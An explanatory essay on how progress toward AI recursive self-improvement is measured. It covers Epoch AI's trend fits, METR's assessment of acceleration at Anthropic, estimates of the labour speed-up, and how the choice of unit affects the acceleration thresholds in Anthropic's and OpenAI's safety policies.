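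Turchin objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity. Writers often compare recursive self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons release more neutrons. But neutrons are physical, whereas IQ, Turchin says, is "only a measure, with no physical existence". This is part of what he means by saying that intelligence is not linear. In his example, one AI solves ten out of ten tasks of difficulty 100, while another solves nine out of ten tasks of difficulty 110 and fails badly on the tenth. Their average performance is about the same, but the first is the better driver because it is reliable, and the second may be the better scientist.

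Turchin would describe a system by its chance of success on every possible task. A new version might raise typical performance, make rare failures rarer, carry a skill over to new tasks, or get better at improving itself. Each of these could speed up while the others slowed down, so there would be no single rate of improvement. He isn't entirely consistent, since he also says that improving something twofold and then threefold leaves it six times better. Gains multiply this way for a program's speed, which has a true zero, but not for its IQ.

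### Consequences that need no scale of intelligence

Anyone worried about an intelligence explosion can reply that its practical consequences don't depend on how people measure intelligence. If AI systems go from assisting a laboratory's researchers to replacing them all within a year, governments have a year to respond, whether an index of intelligence rose by 10 points or a thousandfold. Chalmers similarly argued that one can replace the notion of intelligence with any capacity that helps to create systems with more of that capacity, together with whatever other abilities increase with it.

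People can also track many of these consequences directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to computing rather than staff, and how often AI systems make high-stakes decisions. The first two can be measured in hours and dollars, which have true zeros. The paper also recommends using several metrics together, because no single one tracks automation perfectly.

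The reply is sound for events that have already happened, but a forecast still needs a scale. Suppose three forecasters in year eight of the invented history try to predict when the system will reach 100 on the index, and each draws a straight line through the same last two yearly results. The one who works in x predicts year ten. The one who works in y sees a rise from 128 to 256 and a target of 1,024, and predicts year fourteen. The one who works in z predicts it will never happen, because no straight line reaches infinity.

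### Epoch AI's comparison of trends

One safeguard is to look for acceleration on several measures. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite on a fixed date, and checked how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fit.

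Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fitted those three best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate of growth.

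WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and can't use outside tools, and companies had not been training them for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

Epoch AI measured time horizons on a logarithmic scale, which makes its finding of acceleration stronger than it may sound. If the horizon doubles each year, from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8, the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4 hours, so progress measured in hours accelerates. On a logarithmic scale, the same doublings form a straight line. Epoch AI counted the horizon as accelerating only because the doublings had become more frequent.

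The three positive results are not fully independent, because Epoch AI built its general index and the mathematics index with nearly the same formula, and so with the same choice of unit. But Epoch AI also used a version of that formula for WeirdML, so the formula alone did not produce the acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Epoch AI used public results. The most detailed outside evidence about a single company is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who were at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

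The data covered training methods, computing power, headcount and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR also lists forecasts of a future model's results, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

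Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to say which of its conclusions depended on redacted material, and noted that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

The public part of the case relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The web page *epoch ai* describes it as drawing on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's and outsiders cannot recompute them. METR compared progress since October 2025 with the earlier pace:

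| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 |

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It suggests that the drop to 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

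METR's researchers guess that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. They call this estimate substantially uncertain and think other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, but they are confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. The reasons for the 80% figure are redacted, so readers can't check the number that matters most to recursive self-improvement.

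### What "two years of past progress" assumes

METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made roughly two years of past progress in one year. Measuring progress in years would avoid the problem of units if we were comparing two laboratories that had made the same advance. If one laboratory took two years to go from the level of model A to that of model B, and another took one, the second was twice as fast in any unit that ranks the models correctly.

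Anthropic's case is different because its latest models are at levels that no model had reached before, so nobody saw how long the old process would have taken to get there. To say that it would have taken two years, METR has to extend the old trend upward and assume that a one-point gain on the index represents the same amount of progress at the top as further down.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) estimates from METR's graph that the recent trend is about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15. If the old trend had ended at 130, and someone redefined the index so that each point above 130 counted for half, the latest year's gain would shrink from 29 points to 14.5. The acceleration would disappear, even though the redefined index would rank every model as before.

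Epoch AI's formula gives some reason not to halve those points, because a gap of a given size between capability and difficulty has the same effect anywhere on the scale. But every benchmark also has its own slope, so anyone who halves the gaps above 130 can double the slopes of the benchmarks that are that hard, and the predicted scores will hardly change. Only benchmarks that separate models both below and above 130 fix the relative size of the points, and most benchmarks separate models over a limited range. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers noise in the scores but not this kind of choice about the scale.

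The estimated acceleration depends on the curve fitted to the data as well as the scale. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, there is a case that Mythos was a single jump and the pace did not otherwise change. He thinks the unreleased models refute this, and adding them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, which is less than a doubling, also fits the data quite well.

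### Did Anthropic speed up, or catch up?

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, gives the most interesting sceptical reading of METR's result. The industry's best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. This was really a speed-up at OpenAI, which led the field for a while afterwards. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If AI agents had added a second acceleration, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has had one doubling, and Anthropic's may simply be the gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving late.

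This account would also help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when other developers are added. Their earlier pace already included OpenAI's speed-up, so there was less room for a later one.

A similar effect appears in revenue, another possible measure of progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $10 million and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

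METR partly answers nostalgebraist by suggesting that the causes of the acceleration may have changed over time. Its researchers accept that factors other than AI helped to start it, but attribute most of the present pace to AI. Both accounts predict much the same line on the graph, so the public scores can't show which is right, though the redacted evidence might.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that the scores measure the right thing. Companies train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and these benchmarks consist of tasks with such answers. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers and the people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. METR limits its estimate to well-specified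 tasks, so this finding does not contradict it. But news coverage can easily leave that limit out. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), opens by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Companies and commentators also express acceleration in units of work, and these figures tend to be much larger. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI said in September its AI agents did three days of work for every day done by its human researchers. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies that its researchers get more than twice as much done if each line is as good as before, though others at METR disagree.

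Speeding up researchers' labour speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because researchers also need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making researchers four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from METR's doubling of progress to the speed-up in labour it would require. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that progress comes from both more computation and better algorithms. Suppose each contributes a factor of three in a normal year, for a combined factor of nine. Doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one, which is a factor of 81. If computation still contributes only three, algorithms have to contribute 27,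 which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times the normal pace.

New algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour when computing power for experiments is unchanged. Discovering algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for this help at present is tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff informally report.

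Doubled progress, tenfold labour and eightfold code could therefore all describe one laboratory in one year. Cotra's calculation also shows why a straight line on the index does not rule out a strengthening feedback loop, since growing help from AI may be offsetting harder problems. But the tenfold figure depends on the square-root assumption and on AI having caused the doubling, so the calculation does not apply if nostalgebraist is right about the cause. Cotra also argues that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

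### How safety thresholds adopt a measure

Two companies' safety policies include measures of acceleration, and the choice of unit affects when the companies have to act. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends stronger safeguards once the company's models could replace its entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or once AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration". The second condition applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause and that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

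Anthropic defines "twice the rate" as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, which is also the one behind Cotra's calculation, computation and algorithms together contribute a factor of nine in a normal year, so the doubled rate means a factor of 81. Someone who simply doubled nine would get 18 and conclude much sooner that the threshold had been crossed. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote the threshold in terms of "effective scaling", the combined growth of computation and algorithmic efficiency, but the threshold now refers to aggregate capabilities. The two versions agree only if capability, as Anthropic measures it, rises by the same amount each time effective computation doubles.

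Small differences in measurement now affect whether the early-warning threshold has been met. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR read the private version of the same risk report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

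By November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra judged from METR's assessment that it already had. Her conclusion is a fair reading of the central estimate, especially as the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, but other readings are also fair because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well below two and dprkay's alternative slope is 1.63. The condition about replacing the whole research staff is harder to meet but easier to interpret, because it can be judged without a scale of capability.

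OpenAI has used time instead. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, one sign of the most serious level of self-improvement is an improvement as large as the step from its o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks). That pace must last for several months. This wording may have changed, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Weeks are a clearer unit than index points, but someone still has to judge whether a new model is as large a step as o1 to o3. If companies release smaller updates more often, the time per generation falls even though progress hasn't accelerated.

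If generations are equal in size, OpenAI's 2025 threshold requires five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's requires twice its own earlier pace. A laboratory could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and remain far below OpenAI's.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), has since proposed that companies could share a measure of how well a model predicts text before it goes through the later stages of training. This is usually scored by the loss, where lower is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76.

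Loss has a true zero, which means perfect prediction, but no model can reach it because part of any text is unpredictable. The lowest possible loss is unknown, and it affects how large a gain appears. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 59% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.6, and 79% if it were 0.7.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in December that each company measures loss on its own code, so the scales cannot be compared. He also pointed out that GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. The index therefore shows about a year's worth of progress at the pace before October 2025, all of it from later training, where the loss shows none. Kaplan warns that if companies agreed to limit only the loss, they would put more effort into later training, which may be more dangerous.
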